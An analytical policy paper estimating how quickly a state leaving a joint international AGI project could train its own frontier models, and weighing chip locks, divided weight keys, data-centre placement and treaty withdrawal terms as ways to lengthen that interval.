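The stages in the middle column add up to 30 months, but the total is 23 because seven months of work on chips and staff happen while engineers rebuild the software. Finishing the software a month earlier would save a month, but bringing the staff home a month earlier would save no time. A member that wanted to shorten its breakout would therefore spend first on software and extra chips. The remaining members would gain little by delaying its staff unless the delay lasted more than six months.

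If the member did the three preparatory jobs in secret, the others would see only the last 17 of the middle column's 23 months.

These totals fit the AI companies' records fairly well. Meta needed ten months after it rebuilt its team, xAI needed 28 months, and Anthropic needed about three years. The middle column's estimate of the chip time needed for experiments is still optimistic. The final run takes up well over half of the chip time in that column, compared with 10 to 23 percent at the three companies. If the final run took the same share as MiniMax's, the middle total would be about four years.

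The assumption that methods do not improve, by contrast, lengthens the estimate. If methods improved threefold a year and the member could use the improvements, the run in the middle column would shrink from ten months to four by the time the member was ready to start it, cutting the total from 23 months to 17. But the project's best model may have taken far more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and the same improvement in methods, the middle total would be 32 months.

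A member that lost its chips altogether would have to add the years it takes to build a site and find new ones.

### How quickly a follower closes a gap

Adding up the time each stage takes ignores what a follower keeps learning from the leader along the way. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a model that includes this learning. Gan wrote it to study a pause agreement between two rival powers, but it applies to any leader and follower.

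In the model, a follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research at a speed *a*, and it learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap every month. If the gap is *G*, the follower moves at a speed of a + δG. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed and reaches zero after

T* = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where *G* is the gap on the day the leader stopped. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and slows down as it narrows, since there is less left to learn. The last part of the catch-up depends almost entirely on the follower's own research.

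This is why a six-month lead can take twelve months to close. If the gap is 1 on the day the leader stops, a follower that had been keeping pace six months behind was advancing by one-sixth of that gap each month. For the catch-up to take twelve months, about 80 percent of this speed has to come from diffusion, which makes δ about 0.133 and *a* about 0.034. The follower then closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the other 31 percent in the next six. With its own research alone, it would need about thirty months.

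Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. These are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. Diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight. In Gan's full version, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, the original two figures give a δ of 10.6 percent a month, with diffusion supplying 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Gan notes that nobody has measured this share directly.

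In the full version, the catch-up time also shortens the longer the leader pauses, because both countries keep installing chips. A follower that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6 months instead of twelve, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A state that left a joint project late would therefore tend to catch up faster, if its stock of chips had grown along with the other members'.

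The formula depends on the departing member's research speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. After the exit, the remaining members have 900,000 chips and the departing member has 100,000, a ratio of nine to one, so it would do research at a third of their speed. If it could use only 50,000 chips, it would work at a little under a quarter of their speed. Both speeds are higher than that of Gan's follower, which does research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, about what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would give.

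With a δ of 10.6 percent, a member that has no weights and starts from the best free model, about seven months behind the project's, would match the project's exit-day model after 11 months with 100,000 chips or 13 months with 50,000. The stage estimates were 10 and 23 months. The two methods differ by only one month for the well-placed member, with 100,000 chips, but by ten for the middle one, with 50,000. This is mostly because the follower in Gan's model improves a little every day, while a real one gets nothing from a training run until it ends.

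With 5,000 chips, the formula still gives less than two years, which can't be right because a single training run the size of Grok 4's would take eight years. Gan's equation assumes that diffusion does not depend on the follower's own computing power. That is reasonable for a large country with plenty of chips, but not for a state whose data centres have been switched off. Training time therefore has to be calculated separately and treated as a minimum.

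### A member that starts level

A member that leaves with the weights and the project's methods has no gap to close on the first day. For such a state, what matters is how quickly it falls behind, and Gan has an equation for that as well. If the leader keeps moving at a speed ν, the gap tends towards

G* = (ν − a) / δ

and gets there gradually, so that a member starting level has a gap of G*(1 − e^(−δt)) after *t* months. The leader pulls away at first, but as the gap widens, more leaks to the follower each month, until the two effects balance.

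If the project makes one month of progress per month, ν is 1 and the gap is the lag in months. The departing member with 100,000 chips has an *a* of one-third. At a δ of 10.6 percent, its lag settles at (1 − 1/3) / 0.106, or about 6.3 months. It would be 4.5 months behind after a year and 5.8 after two. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of diffusion. The last column gives the number of chips the member would need to stay within six months of the remaining members permanently if they had 900,000.

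| Share of the gap that leaks each month | Lag after 1 year | Lag after 2 years | Eventual lag | Chips needed to stay within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% (Gan's simple version) | 4.0 months | 4.8 | 5.0 | 37,000 |
| 10.6% (Gan's full version) | 4.5 months | 5.8 | 6.3 | 118,000 |
| 5.3% | 5.9 months | 9.0 | 12.5 | 417,000 |
| None | 8 months | 16 | No limit | 900,000 |

The gap between 37,000 and 118,000 chips comes only from the two ways of fitting the same judgement about a six-month lead. By this arithmetic, the example's member is close to the six-month standard, and small changes in δ decide whether it passes. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the lag much more than halving the number of chips. The eventual lag is 7.2 months with 50,000 chips and δ at 10.6 percent, and 12.5 months with all 100,000 chips and half that rate of diffusion.

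The real lag would be longer for several reasons. The equation assumes the member starts research on the day it leaves. If it needs six months to get its cluster and software working, it starts six months behind. Its staff would also be smaller than the project's. In the weeks-per-step model described earlier, a member with a tenth of the chips does research about a tenth as fast as the project, rather than a third as fast, and at that speed the lag settles at 8.5 months.

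Sanctions would lengthen the lag over time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the remaining members keep to that pace and the departing member gets no new chips, its research speed relative to theirs halves every year, from a third to a sixth to a twelfth. The lag then approaches 1/δ, or about 9.4 months, which is the equation's lag for a follower that does no research. That is near the top of the range for the lag of open-weight models, so the calibration is at least not absurd. But the equation does not account for whether the member has enough chips to train models using what it learns, and with an ageing cluster it eventually would not.

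Catching up is also easier than getting ahead. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower overtakes a leader that has paused for three years, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is too slow to keep it in the lead.

If the United States left MacAskill's project and took half of the machines, however, neither side would have an advantage in compute. Gan calculates that a follower with as many chips as the leader, six months behind and learning nothing from it, would catch up in 4.4 months with a leader that had stopped advancing. That figure would apply to the remaining members if they had lost the best models.

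### Once AI systems do the research

Once a programme reaches the last finish line, automated AI research, its lead in months is a poor measure of how far ahead it is. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months for a developer running at full speed. In the model, the same compute produces ten times as much research progress at the end of the period as at the beginning, so the developer makes the first half of the progress in about 15 months and the second half in three.

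On Gan's capability index, where the whole stretch counts as 1, a follower six months behind is only 0.06 short of the leader at the start. When the leader reaches 1, a follower still six months behind is at 0.29, so the gap is about twelve times as wide. Abecassis and colleagues expected this widening. Its size depends on the assumed tenfold speed-up, for which there is no evidence yet, but a much smaller speed-up would also widen the gap.

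The date of a member's exit would then matter more than its stock of chips. A member that left with the weights after the project had such systems would have them too, while one that left a year earlier would be behind a project that was about to speed up.

### What Plan A assumes about a secret programme

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives the most detailed published estimate of a small programme trying to catch a much larger one. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to count their chips, inspect each other's data centres and raise the capability of their AI at the same controlled pace. The danger is that one of them hides some chips and secretly builds a rival programme.

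In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and its secret programme takes more than ten years to reach superintelligence. The world has some 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who helped with the scenario, inspectors would trace 98.5 percent of all chips, and a programme using the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts the project's median estimate of what a well-run Chinese effort could divert at about 0.5 percent of the world's compute.

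Readers have objected that ten years seems far too long when the agreement takes effect only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The scenario's defenders reply that compute drives progress and the hidden programme has very little. It has one two-hundredth of the compute that works on research, so under Gan's assumption about compute it would move at roughly one-fourteenth of the normal speed and take about fourteen years to do a year's work. Leaked methods would shorten this. The co-author thinks about 38 percent of total progress would reach a secret programme if all research were open to inspection, as Plan A prefers, and 7 percent under tight secrecy.

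The hidden programme has five times as many chips as the departing member in the example, but it still needs more than a decade because what matters is a programme's share of compute rather than its number of chips. The example's member has a tenth of the project's compute at 2025 scale, but 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only one two-thousandth of the world's total in Plan A's 2029. Leading companies need a far larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

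Most of the differences between an open exit and a hidden programme make the open exit faster. A state that leaves openly can run every chip it holds and recruit in public. It can also leave with far more than half a percent of the total, since it takes machines that inspectors already know about. The decade in Plan A is the time to reach superintelligence, while a departing member might only want to match last year's model.

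A defector could also gain from methods that everyone had agreed not to use. In Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and governments decide which are too dangerous to implement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by implementing all the banned techniques, and that a single project doing this in secret might have superintelligence within a week. That claim is extreme, and it depends on the defector having a great deal of compute. But a joint AI project that held back its best methods for safety reasons would have a similar weakness, because its members' researchers would know them.

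A state that leaves openly could face a faster leader than one that runs a secret programme. In Plan A, the hidden programme is trying to catch countries that are deliberately moving slowly. After an open exit, the remaining members of a joint project would know on the first day and could drop any limits on their own pace, which would raise ν in Gan's equation. The scenario's co-author also thinks a breakdown of the whole agreement is the larger danger, and puts the chance of collapse or serious decline at about 50 percent in ten years, compared with roughly 20 percent for a secret programme overtaking the deal. An open exit by a large member would be more like the breakdown than the secret programme.

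### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below are calculated from the example, not taken from any study. They count months from the decision to leave. The first finish line, matching the project's best model on the day of the exit, has two rows because a state could get such a model without training it.

| Finish line | Low | Middle | High | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
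| Run a model as good as the project's on exit day | Under 1 month | 6 months | 10 months | Whether the member keeps a full copy of the weights |
| Train such a model itself | 10 months | 23 months | 43 months | Size of the run compared with the number of usable chips |
| Stay within six months of the frontier with its own models | 6 months | Not reached, about 7 months behind | Not reached, about 14 months behind | How fast the project's methods leak |
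| Have AI systems that do AI research | Under 1 month | 19 months | 26 months | When the project itself gets there |

In the top row, the low figure is for a member that has the weights and working chips. The other figures are the time until someone releases a free model that is just as good, and they would be longer if the project kept its models private.

The low estimate for the six-month standard assumes the member has the weights, all 100,000 chips and very little disruption. The member takes two months to set up, two to train the copied model further and two to test it, so the new model is ready just as the old one falls six months behind. In the middle case the member has 50,000 chips and methods leak at Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month, and in the high case they leak half as fast. The member's programme then produces new models, but none meets the standard.

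In the last row, the low case assumes that the member leaves with the weights after the project has such systems. The other cases assume that the project gets them a year after the exit and that the member follows after the lags in the row above.

The high figures all assume that the member keeps at least 50,000 working chips, so none of them is an upper limit. If a remote shut-off left it with 5,000, training a frontier model would take longer than the chips are likely to last.

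## Which technical arrangements would lengthen the interval?

The stage estimates depend on what a departing member can keep: working chips, a copy of the weights, people who know the methods, and engineers who can maintain a cluster. Members could agree in advance to limit how much of each a departing member could keep. Nobody has tried any of the arrangements below in a joint AI project, so their effects are estimated from the example.

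### Remote shut-off and licences that expire

In his Forethought paper, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to a kill switch for the project's data centres. The switch is meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres on its soil once the project has built AGI. It would also work against a smaller host country.

An expiring licence for the chips is a better design for an exit than an off switch. The remaining members can stop the chips by not renewing the licence, whereas an off switch requires them to get an order into a building that the departing state controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests a version for exported chips, which would need periodic authorisation from their supplier so that smuggled chips became less useful over time.

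*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states could share such a lock. It uses a hardware design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a small extra processor, called the guarantee processor. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of the states that share control. These keys let a device check digital signatures but not produce them. A government signs a licence for one device, the guarantee processor checks the signature against the stored key, and the AI chip works until the licence expires. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device disables itself.

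In the simplest version, the government of the country where the chip is located signs the licence. This would not work against an exit, because the departing state could sign its own licence. Several states therefore have to hold keys, and the arrangement's effectiveness depends mostly on how many signatures a renewal needs. The table shows the effect of that number for MacAskill's nine founders, assuming that the departing member holds one of the nine keys and signs for its own renewal.

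| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Partners the departing member must win over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9 | None |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 8 |

Aarne and Petrie discuss both ends of this range. They like requiring only one signature, because nobody could then lose their machines unless all the key-holders agreed. In a joint project, that rule would work only if each member's key did not count for machines on its own soil. MacAskill's plan corresponds to the last row. Stricter rules also let one or a few members stop everyone else's work, which could discourage states from joining.

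The length of the licence matters too. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of how long each update to a chip's rules might last. A three-month operating licence would be too long. A member could leave the day after a renewal, and its 100,000 chips, at 40 percent of nominal speed, would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP before the licence ran out, which is about 60 percent of a run the size of Grok 4's. Three months is also longer than the 64 days that a member with the weights would need to train its copy further. A one-week licence would allow about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5 percent of a Grok 4-sized run, but any fault that stopped renewals for a week would also stop the project.

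A complete shut-off would also cut off hospitals, ministries and companies that use the project's models. Aarne and Petrie suggest a floor that would let small clusters always run anything and let larger ones keep running models that the states had once approved as safe. With that floor, the 40,000 chips at the smaller sites in the mixed case would keep serving the state's own citizens. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists two narrower controls. Multiparty control requires several parties to sign before a frontier training run can begin, and a limit on networking keeps chips from working together in large numbers. Either would deny a departing member the training run but leave it most other uses, so governments might accept these controls more readily than a complete shut-off.

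A state that holds the hardware may eventually defeat any lock on it. Aarne and Petrie think tamper protection would need to be backed by inspections, and inspectors would probably lose access soon after an exit. Hendrycks and colleagues say firmware controls are not meant to give perfect security. A lock is therefore best treated as a delay when estimating breakout time, and there is no public evidence on how long that delay would be.

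### How much of this exists in late 2026

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors do not and should not have kill switches, arguing that they would be a gift to hackers. This objection has some force for a joint project, since one flaw in a lock shared by all its chips could stop a million of them at once. Requiring several signatures would reduce the danger from a stolen key but not from a flaw in the lock.

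Software can already track where AI chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, but it cannot turn them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, stresses that a chip with them would keep working after someone moved it. Tracking helps to catch smugglers, but it would add little in an open exit, because everybody already knows where the departing member's chips are.

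American law is also moving towards tracking and licensing advanced chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March that would accept periodic on-site audits and give the department up to a year to act. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify a licence before it could operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A joint project would need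 this kind of licence check, and would also need to give more than one government a key to the licensing system.

Strong locks on chips are probably several years away. The commentary on the draft treaty against superintelligence on the website If Anyone Builds It, citing a 2024 report, estimates that they would take two to five years to develop and that weaker versions could be ready in months. It adds that there had been no significant progress since that report. Fitting locks to existing chips might take one to two years if someone was already tracking them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is also cautious about security features built into chips, which still pose unsolved technical problems, and warns that states may have to replace insecure chips altogether.

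Even two to five years may be optimistic here, because the estimate assumes a capable state that would suffer badly if others caught it cheating. A member that has left openly has nothing to hide, so a lock would have to withstand a determined effort to break it, without time pressure from inspectors. A project that started in 2027 with today's chips would at first have to rely on the foreign operator's control of logins and encryption keys.

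The extra hardware for the locks would cost little compared with the chips. Aarne and Petrie use 5 percent as an illustrative overhead, or 10 percent if two rival blocs each supplied a guarantee processor so that neither had to trust the other's. At the treaty website's price of about $31,000 for an H100, the example project's million chips would cost $31 billion and the locks another $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion.

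### Dividing the weights

In MacAskill's plan, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founding members. Unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree, or six if there were nine. Forethought's newsletter version of the plan, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests in a footnote using Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret so that a set number of holders can recover it but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

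Suppose three countries want to protect the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

y = 7 + 3x

Country A receives 10, the value of the line at x = 1. Country B receives 13, the value at x = 2, and Country C receives 16, the value at x = 3. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and find the secret, 7, which is its height at x = 0. Country A alone can't do this, because a line through one point can have any slope and so any height at x = 0. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint at all. To require six holders out of nine, the computer uses a curve with five random coefficients instead of one, and five shares then reveal nothing about the secret.

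The project would split the encryption key this way rather than the weights, because each share is as long as the secret and a key is tiny compared with a frontier model's weights. Every member could store a full encrypted copy of the weights. A departing member would hold one share and need five more to unlock them. The eight remaining members could still unlock the weights and encrypt them again under a new key, which would make the departed member's share useless for any later version. If four members left together, the remaining five would be one share short of unlocking the weights.

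This protects the weights only in storage. To run a model, a chip multiplies the user's input by the weights, so it must hold the decrypted weights in memory. Training also requires the decrypted weights, and changes them at every step. Existing methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a frontier model. Somebody must therefore reassemble the key and unlock the weights at every site that runs or trains the model.

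Six governments also could not approve each restart by hand. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped about once every three hours, and each restart loads the saved weights from storage. The project would have to leave the unlocked key in the data centre or approve restarts automatically, and either would give the host a better chance of getting the weights.

Whether the divided key protects anything after an exit depends on where the model runs. It gives no protection if members run their own copies, as the OECD article recommends. It works well if the project runs the model at a few sites under its own control and the other members use it over a network, because a departing member loses access and keeps no copy. As a middle option, the project could unlock the weights only inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the chip. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT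 for AI*, enclaves are common on ordinary chips but less so on the most advanced ones.

Locks are weaker at protecting weights than at limiting training. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker training in secret would have to compromise many devices, while one might be enough to extract a model. They propose testing one finished device in every thousand. By their formula, testers would have a 99 percent chance of sampling at least one tampered device if there were 5,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance if there were one.

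Splitting a key needs no new technology, and the project could do it on its first day. However, it would slow decisions and shift some power to the smaller founders, since the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes but only one of the nine key shares.

### Where the data centres stand

If the machines are concentrated in one country, no member except the host can keep them after leaving. If the host held all one million H100-equivalents in the example, any other member would leave with perhaps 5,000 chips of its own, which would need eight years for a run the size of Grok 4's. The treaty website also favours centralised chips because they are easier to monitor, and easier to switch off or destroy if a state persistently breaks the rules. But if the host left, it would keep all the project's chips, and the remaining members would have to start again.

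Concentration is also the cheapest option if the host builds quickly. The Carnegie Endowment modelled the returns on data centres and found that they depend more on getting a site online fast than on energy prices or tax incentives. Each site that a project moves from the United States to Germany for political balance would take about a year and a half longer to start.

Alternatively, the project could spread its chips so thinly that no member hosts enough for a frontier run. To make a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP take at least two years at 40 percent of nominal speed, the project would have to limit each member to about 20,000 chips. It would then need 50 host countries for one million chips. MacAskill's proposal has nine founding members, and the eight smaller ones would host 62,500 chips each on average, enough to finish that run in under eight months. Spreading chips by country is therefore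 not enough for a project of this size and membership, but it could work if most sites had chips with limited networking and did only inference, so that only a few sites could train models.

Putting sites in countries outside the project would separate the machines from the people who know how to use them. A departing member would keep its researchers but have no cluster, while the host would have a cluster but few people who could train a frontier model on it. The project would have to trust the host instead, and the host could use its position without seizing the site, for example by imposing new rules on tax or data. Shipping advanced chips to some of the obvious locations also requires American approval. Since November 2026, an interim Commerce Department rule has required licences to send them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia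 scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule also restricts remote use of chips in third countries, which could make it harder for a departing member to rent a replacement cluster.

In Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China slow down together, each side's newest computers stand on territory the other side can reach, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*. A side that broke the deal would therefore lose the machines it needed to profit from breaking it. This arrangement suits rivals who would plausibly attack each other's data centres. Allies in a joint project probably would not attack, and exchanging sites would not help them. If Canada's machines stood in Germany and Germany's stood in Canada, each country would still have the other's machines on its soil when it left the project.

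MacAskill mentions a variant that would not require an attack. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of all the project's chips and could destroy its own chips at any time. He suggests this because the United States might not accept a kill switch controlled by others. If the departing member owned a tenth of the chips at each site, the other owners could destroy 90,000 of the 100,000 on its territory. The remaining 10,000 would need four years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The owners' mechanism for destroying chips would have to work after the host had taken over the building, so this variant depends on the same unfinished technology as a remote shut-off.

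### Knowledge, maintenance and spare parts

A project can also limit what each member's people learn. Suppose that training a frontier model draws on five specialities: data, the main run, further training, the software that runs the cluster, and testing. In the example, seven or eight senior researchers go home. If the project had assigned each of them to a speciality at random, seven people would cover about four of the five on average, and would cover all five about one time in five. If it had kept that country's nationals to two specialities, the state would have to build expertise in the other three outside the project, much as the British had to work out practical steps that none of their people had seen at Los Alamos.

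The rule would delay a small member less than it first appears to, because such a member probably lacks something it would need anyway. The rule would be hard to apply to the United States, which would presumably supply too many of the staff to be kept out of three specialities. Dividing the work also slows the project, since people who cannot see each other's results repeat mistakes, and some of the best researchers would refuse to work that way. However, a project could adopt the rule immediately, and it needs no hardware.

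The project could also control maintenance. It would employ the technicians at every site, own the spare parts, and store them outside the host country, so that no site held more than a few weeks' supply. American policy on chipmaking machines offers a partial precedent. According to Eastland, the Match Act, another part of the defence package, would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned the servicing outright.

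Cutting off a departing member's supply of spare parts would slow its training run only gradually. On 50,000 chips, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about nine and a half months if no chips fail permanently. If 2 percent of the chips fail each month and nobody replaces them, it takes ten and a half months, and at 5 percent a month it takes thirteen. A member planning to leave could stockpile parts beforehand, although the project would see the orders if every part had to come through its stores. Members would have some extra downtime while parts travel.

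### What each measure adds in the example

The table starts from the middle case, in which a member without the weights has 50,000 usable chips and needs 23 months to train a model as good as the project's best on the day the member left. Each row changes one thing. The delay lengths are assumptions, chosen to show how the stages respond to delay.

| Arrangement | What changes | Months in total |
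|---|---|---|
| None | | 23 |
| A lock that holds for 6 months | Chips ready in month 6 instead of month 3 | 23 |
| A lock that holds for 18 months | Chips ready in month 18 | 35 |
| No more than 20,000 chips per member | Final run takes 24 months instead of 10 | 37 |
| Other owners destroy nine-tenths of the site | Final run takes 48 months on 10,000 chips | 61 |
| Staff confined to a few specialities | Software takes 10 months and experiments 8 | 31 |
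| Project keeps the spare parts | Final run takes 10.5 to 13 months | 24–26 |

The six-month lock does not lengthen the interval, because the state's engineers are rebuilding their software during those months anyway and could do so on the 5,000 chips in universities and government laboratories. Combining an 18-month lock with confined staff gives an interval of 39 months, four fewer than if their separate effects added up in full, because the state rebuilds its software while it works on the lock. Combining a limit on hosted chips with confined staff gives the full sum, 45 months, because these measures lengthen stages that happen one after the other.

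The table has no row for dividing the weights because the middle case already assumes the member leaves without them. Dividing them would affect a member that would otherwise leave with a copy. With 100,000 chips, that member would need ten months to match the old model, whereas with a copy it would have a better one after six.

Better training methods reduce some of these gains. With the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, breakout takes 17 months in the middle case and 23 with the limit of 20,000 chips, so the limit adds six months instead of fourteen. With the 18-month lock, breakout takes 26 months. The lock still adds nine months, down from twelve, because better methods shorten the training run but not the time the chips are locked. To keep a limit on hosted chips as effective as when the members agreed to it, the project would have to cut it by about two-thirds every year.

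## What should the agreement require of a member that leaves?

Chip locks and divided keys need a legal basis. If the remaining members refuse to renew a chip licence without an agreed rule that allows it, the departing member can claim that they broke the agreement first. Written terms can also set a notice period and specify who owns the machines and what happens to the staff, which hardware can't do. The terms below come from general treaty law, nuclear agreements and two proposals to limit AI.

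### The default law of withdrawal

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, compares negotiating an exit clause to discussing divorce before the wedding. Most treaties have such a clause. Where one is missing, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 supplies the rules. (The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law.)

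Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 gives a party no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

If a joint AI project's agreement had no exit clause, its members could reasonably disagree about whether one of them may leave. A departing member would argue that no government intends to join a technical partnership permanently, and the others would reply that nobody pools data centres with partners who are free to leave. If the departing member won, it would still have to give a year's notice, which is longer than several arms treaties require.

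A state can also leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally, but Article 62 makes this hard. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke suggests one likely case under an agreement to limit AI, in which an outsider gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. In a joint project, a member might point to the arrival of AGI, but founders who set out to build AGI could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it. A member would have a better argument if the largest member took over the project.

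A state that invokes Article 62 must normally notify the other parties and wait at least three months. If one of them objects, the parties have twelve months to settle the dispute before any of them can start conciliation. A contested exit could therefore take fifteen months to reach conciliation, longer than a well-placed member would need to train its own model.

A state can normally leave only the whole treaty, so a member of a joint project could not stop sharing its data centres and keep its access to the models. Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, leaving ends a state's duty to carry out the treaty but does not cancel rights and obligations that already exist. Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, adds that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect, which would include copying the weights illegally. But MacAskill's limit on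 training outside the project would end on the day of the exit unless the founders had written into the agreement that it continued.

### Why states still dispute North Korea's notice

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and describe the events. (Finke's survey of older treaties gives six months, which is a mistake.)

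In March 1993, North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May the Security Council called on it to reconsider, by thirteen votes to none with two abstentions. In June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. The three months' notice gave other governments time to negotiate, as a notice period is meant to, and North Korea stayed in the treaty for almost ten more years.

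In January 2003 North Korea announced that the suspension was over. It reasoned that all but one day of its notice had already run in 1993, so the withdrawal would take effect the next day. It blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution.

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later. If North Korea's 1993 suspension amounted to a revocation, it had to give a new three months' notice, which would have kept it in the Non-Proliferation Treaty only until April 2003. The lasting dispute is over whether its reasons for leaving counted as extraordinary events, and whether a state that was already breaking its inspection agreement could leave lawfully. The United Nations still counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea, and the United States considers North Korea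 in violation of it.

Nobody can settle whether a withdrawal notice is valid under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the state that wants to leave judges for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving, and no other body can overrule it. A joint AI project could avoid this by naming a court or panel to rule on whether a notice is valid, and by requiring a state that suspends its notice and later revives it to serve the full notice period again. Both rules would be easy to add, but they would not have stopped North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006 and accepted the sanctions that followed.

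### Twelve months or four

Two proposals for agreements that limit AI include a notice period for members that leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets it at 12 months in Article XV of its draft, while Finke recommends four months. Both periods are within the range found in older treaties, most of which Finke surveys.

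| Agreement | Notice |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 12 months, after the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, after about 14 years |

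Under Article XV, the departing state must spend the twelve months helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI once it has left. It must send all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and all advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the agreement's governing council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still take what the draft calls protective actions against it, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions are meant as a last resort, and except in emergencies states should try measures such as sanctions first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their disarmament terms go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

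A year's notice seems long enough for the physical work of removing the servers. At eight chips to a server, the example's 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers, so a team would have to remove about 240 a week. With four months' notice, it would have to remove about 720 a week.

Finke bases the notice period on a threat from outside the agreement, in which a state that never signed acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The signatories must be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that state. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he sets the notice period at four months. Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in those agreements, so about seven in ten required at least as long.

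The two periods differ because they protect different states. MIRI's notice protects the members that stay, so it has to be long enough to disarm the departing member. Finke's period protects the departing member, which must be able to leave quickly enough to respond to an outsider. If builders became faster, Finke would have a reason to shorten his period, but MIRI's team would not.

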